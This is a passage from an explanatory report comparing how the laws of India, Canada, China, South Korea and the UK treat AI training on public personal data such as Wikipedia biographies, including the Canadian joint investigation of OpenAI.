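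To use the exemption, a company would need to know where every fact came from, and most biography corpora have lost the footnotes that could show this. For other facts, the Act requires consent or one of a few "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies and employment. It has no equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interest, so the company would need the footballer's consent to use the rest of his article, whatever safeguards it added. Research is separately exempt if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work meets government standards.

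None of this binds companies yet. Most of the Act takes effect in May 2027, under the timetable the Indian government published in November 2025.

### Canada's list of public sources

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), requires consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers "publicly available" information, but only from sources listed in a regulation. *SOR/2001-7* (Department of Justice Canada, 2001) lists telephone directories, professional directories, public registries, court records, and publications such as magazines, books and newspapers.

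Most of the sources come with a condition. Information in a publication counts as publicly available only "where the individual has provided the information". An interview with the footballer would meet that condition, but a reporter's account of his career would not, nor would a Wikipedia article that strangers compiled from such accounts. Information in a court record counts only if the use relates directly to the purpose for which it is in the record. The victim's name is there so that the court could try the offender, and training a model is unrelated to that purpose.

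Alberta, which has its own privacy law, uses a similar definition. A court ruled on it in May 2025 in a case brought by Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the web. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the judge agreed with Alberta's privacy commissioner that the definition covered only traditional publications, not social media. He then held that such a narrow definition was unconstitutional because it breached freedom of expression (Ahmad, Cassell and Walker, 2025, *Alberta Court Finds Sections of Privacy Law Unconstitutional*). This was the first constitutional test of those provisions. A wider meaning of "publication" would help a company that copies Wikipedia, but Alberta's regulation also requires that it be reasonable to assume the person provided the information, which it is not for the footballer or the victim.

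### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

In April 2023 Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation after someone complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. The privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the next month. Their report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 6 May 2026), covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early versions of ChatGPT.

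OpenAI told the investigators that it collected public web text with its own crawler and from third parties that had already gathered it, including Wikipedia. Public web text made up more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training. Much of what the investigators knew came from the company's statements, staff interviews and tests of the chatbot, because the company would not let them examine its systems.

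The four authorities accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed. They rejected OpenAI's claim that this information was incidental, because there was so much of it and because the company had left in social media, discussion forums and websites aimed at children. A Wikipedia dump contains less of such material, so a company that used only the dump would have a stronger defence on this point.

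The findings on consent apply much more directly to biographies. OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent by leaving information on the open web. The authorities replied that implied consent cannot cover sensitive information, or uses that people could not reasonably expect. They added that people might not know their details were online if someone else had posted them. They said public access to information was not "a carte blanche to collect and use it without limits". They also distinguished "publicly accessible" information, which anyone can read, from the much smaller set that is "publicly available" in the legal sense.

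The authorities agreed that OpenAI had broken the law but disagreed about whether it had since corrected the violations. By the time they reported, OpenAI had retired both models and introduced a tool that masks the names and contact details of private individuals in training text. After OpenAI adapted the tool to a small part of a public test set, the tool found 98% to 99% of the personal details in that test and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of other text.

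| Authority | Finding on consent for public web text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal commissioner | Conditionally resolved | OpenAI may rely on implied consent in future if it greatly reduces the privacy risk |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Unresolved | Their laws require that people volunteered the information for that purpose, or received notice and a chance to refuse |
| Quebec | Unresolved | OpenAI had not shown that people were informed or had agreed |

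The federal commissioner reasoned partly that people now know more about AI and are more likely to expect developers to train on public text. This reasoning treats a practice as justified because it is established, a weakness that critics also find in contextual integrity. It also applies poorly to the footballer, who may know a lot about chatbots but not know that he has a Wikipedia article.

Privacy authorities in British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" for the scraped data used to train its models. They praised the new safeguards, but their laws do not let a company reduce risk instead of obtaining consent. They did not rule on OpenAI's newer models.

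In Quebec, OpenAI also tried to use an exception for journalistic, historical or genealogical material that serves to inform the public. The authority accepted that some of the training text might qualify, such as articles licensed from newspapers, but not everything on the web, and it did not regard ChatGPT's answers as journalism. Encyclopedia text is more likely to count as historical material than forum posts are. But the exception also depends on the use, and training a writing tool on the article would not inform anyone about the footballer.

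The masking tool is meant to keep facts of public interest about public figures, so the prime minister's career would stay in the training text, but the tool should remove the victim's name. At the error rate in OpenAI's test, though, a corpus with 50,000 people mentioned in passing would still name 500 to 1,000 of them. How the tool treats the footballer depends on whether it classes a man with a Wikipedia article and no other public role as a public figure. OpenAI also agreed to test, within six months, a measure that closely fits the case of the actor's child, under which its models would refuse to give the name or birth date of a public figure's minor relative, even when a current web page shows it.

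### Canada's proposed replacement

On 15 June 2026, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-36 to replace PIPEDA (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). The bill was still before Parliament in September, when Rijo (*Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026) expected the autumn session to determine its outcome. The law firm Fasken (2026) describes the bill's broader exceptions to consent as a response to the limits of consent in cases such as training AI on publicly accessible information.

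The most important new exception resembles the GDPR's legitimate interest basis. According to Osler's *Guide to the PPCDA* (2026), a company could use personal information without consent if its interest outweighed any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect on the person. A reasonable person would also have to expect the use, and the company could not use the information to influence the person's behaviour. The company would have to assess the effects on privacy and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Breaches of the consent rules could cost up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

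The footballer's case would then be about as hard to decide as it is in Europe, and would depend on what a reasonable person expects companies to do with encyclopedias. The bill classes all information about under-18s as sensitive, which would count against using the name of the actor's child.

### China and South Korea

Article 27 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets organisations use personal information that the person has disclosed, or that somebody else has lawfully disclosed, "within a reasonable scope". They must stop if the person clearly refuses, and need consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests.

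Because lawful disclosure by others counts, a biography written by volunteers can qualify, whereas in India it cannot qualify as a whole. The company could use the footballer's article until he objected, and he would not have to give reasons, although the GDPR would require them. Using the victim's name is harder to call reasonable, and linking her to the crime in a widely used chatbot could easily have a major effect on her, so the company should ask her first or leave her out. The law's stricter rules on sensitive information normally require separate consent for data about health or religion. Its article on public information does not clearly lift those rules, so a careful company would also leave out the footballer's diagnosis.

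Chinese courts have disagreed about how much a person's refusal should count. In 2019, before this law, a court in Suzhou held that a company could republish official court judgments but had to take one down when a man named in it objected. In a similar dispute in 2021, a Beijing court sided with the company because it gave more weight to the public's interest in open judgments.

South Korea's privacy law has no separate article on publicly available data. It allows use without consent if the company's legitimate interest is "manifestly superior" to the person's rights, which sounds harder to meet than the European test. In July 2024 the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published guidance on using public data for AI, which includes Wikipedia as an example of a source developers use for text. Under the guidance, developers can rely on this ground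 if they have a legitimate purpose, need the data and take enough care that their interest clearly outweighs people's rights. Suggested measures include checking sources, removing identity numbers and filtering a model's answers, and developers can choose those that suit their systems.

A law professor sued a company that had copied his year of birth, education and career from public sources, including his university's website, and sold access to them. The data closely resembled a biography corpus. In 2016 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled for the company. It held that using public information requires no separate consent if the use falls within the range that the person can objectively be taken to have accepted. That range depends on factors such as how the information became public and the purpose of the new use. The court also considered the professor's public role.

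The footballer had a public role when he played, so the ruling probably applies better to the clubs he played for than to his present job. It gives little support to a company that wants to use the victim's name, since she agreed to nothing and had no public role.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. UK law still has no general exemption for public information. The 2025 Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests" that need no balancing test, such as national security, emergencies, crime and protecting vulnerable people. Training AI is not on the list, so a company in Britain has to weigh its interest against the footballer's, as the company in France does. The result would be just as close for him, and the company would find it just as hard to explain why it needs the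 victim's name.

The Act makes it easier for a company to describe its work as research, because it defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. As in the EU, the company still needs a legal ground and safeguards.

In December 2024, after a year of consultation on generative AI, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) concluded that legitimate interest was the only legal ground available for training on scraped personal data, and that developers do not qualify for it automatically. The ICO regards scraping as high-risk "invisible processing", because people do not know it is happening and so cannot use their rights. It expects developers to show why they could not get the data another way, such as by licensing it from a publisher that had informed people. Wikipedia's free licence does not help developers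 meet this expectation, since neither the editors nor the Wikimedia Foundation told the footballer that companies would train on his article.

British law is more permissive than the GDPR about criminal convictions. A company can use data about a conviction if the offender has manifestly made it public, for example in a memoir. This exception does not cover information about the victim in an encyclopedia article about the crime, because the victim did not make it public.

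### Joint statements on scraping

In August 2023 twelve data protection authorities, including those of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Hong Kong, issued a joint statement on scraping. Their central point was that publicly available personal data is still subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions. They addressed the statement mainly to social media companies, which they expected to protect their users from unlawful scraping. They sent it to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X.

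Sixteen authorities endorsed the follow-up, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), in October. It extends the earlier message to organisations that train AI on scraped datasets or on data from their own platforms. Under the statement, websites that permit scraping need a lawful basis for doing so, must be open about it, and must check that the people who take the data follow the rules, because contractual terms alone cannot make scraping lawful.

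That advice was written for companies that control access to their users' profiles. It fits an encyclopedia poorly because the Wikimedia Foundation does not decide who may copy its dumps. The statement also recommends that websites publish only as much personal information as they can protect from unlawful scraping, which an encyclopedia could hardly do without removing its biographies.

The statements are not binding, and the signatories' own laws still differ. No authority from the United States, mainland China, India or South Korea signed either one. In February 2025 the authorities of Australia, South Korea, Ireland, France and the United Kingdom issued a broader statement on data governance for AI, promising to work towards a shared understanding of the legal grounds for training.

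### The laws compared

The table covers companies that are large enough for the law to apply and are not doing academic research. For India, it shows the legal position from May 2027.

| Place | Public information that the law exempts or allows | Volunteer-written biography | Footballer | Crime victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Government records, "widely distributed media", or disclosed by the person | Exempt | Cannot have his article deleted | Exempt if newspapers named her lawfully |
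| Colorado | Government records, or published by the person | Not exempt as a whole | Can ask for deletion of details he did not publish | Can ask for deletion, and the company needs consent for her injuries |
| India | Published by the person or under a legal duty | Not exempt as a whole | Company needs consent for details he did not publish | Company needs consent unless a law required publication |
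| Canada, federal law | Listed sources, and publications only if the person provided the information | Not exempt | Implied consent may be enough with strong safeguards | Company should mask her name |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Defined sources, with conditions that differ | Very unlikely to be exempt | Company must notify him and let him refuse | Notice is unlikely to be enough for sensitive details |
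| China | Lawfully disclosed information, "within a reasonable scope" | Allowed within limits | Allowed until he refuses | Probably needs consent |
| South Korea | No exemption, but allowed if the company's interest is "manifestly superior" | Allowed if it passes the test | Probably allowed with safeguards, at least for his playing career | Probably fails |
| United Kingdom | No general exemption | Needs a legal ground | Close, and depends on safeguards | Company cannot show that it needs her name |
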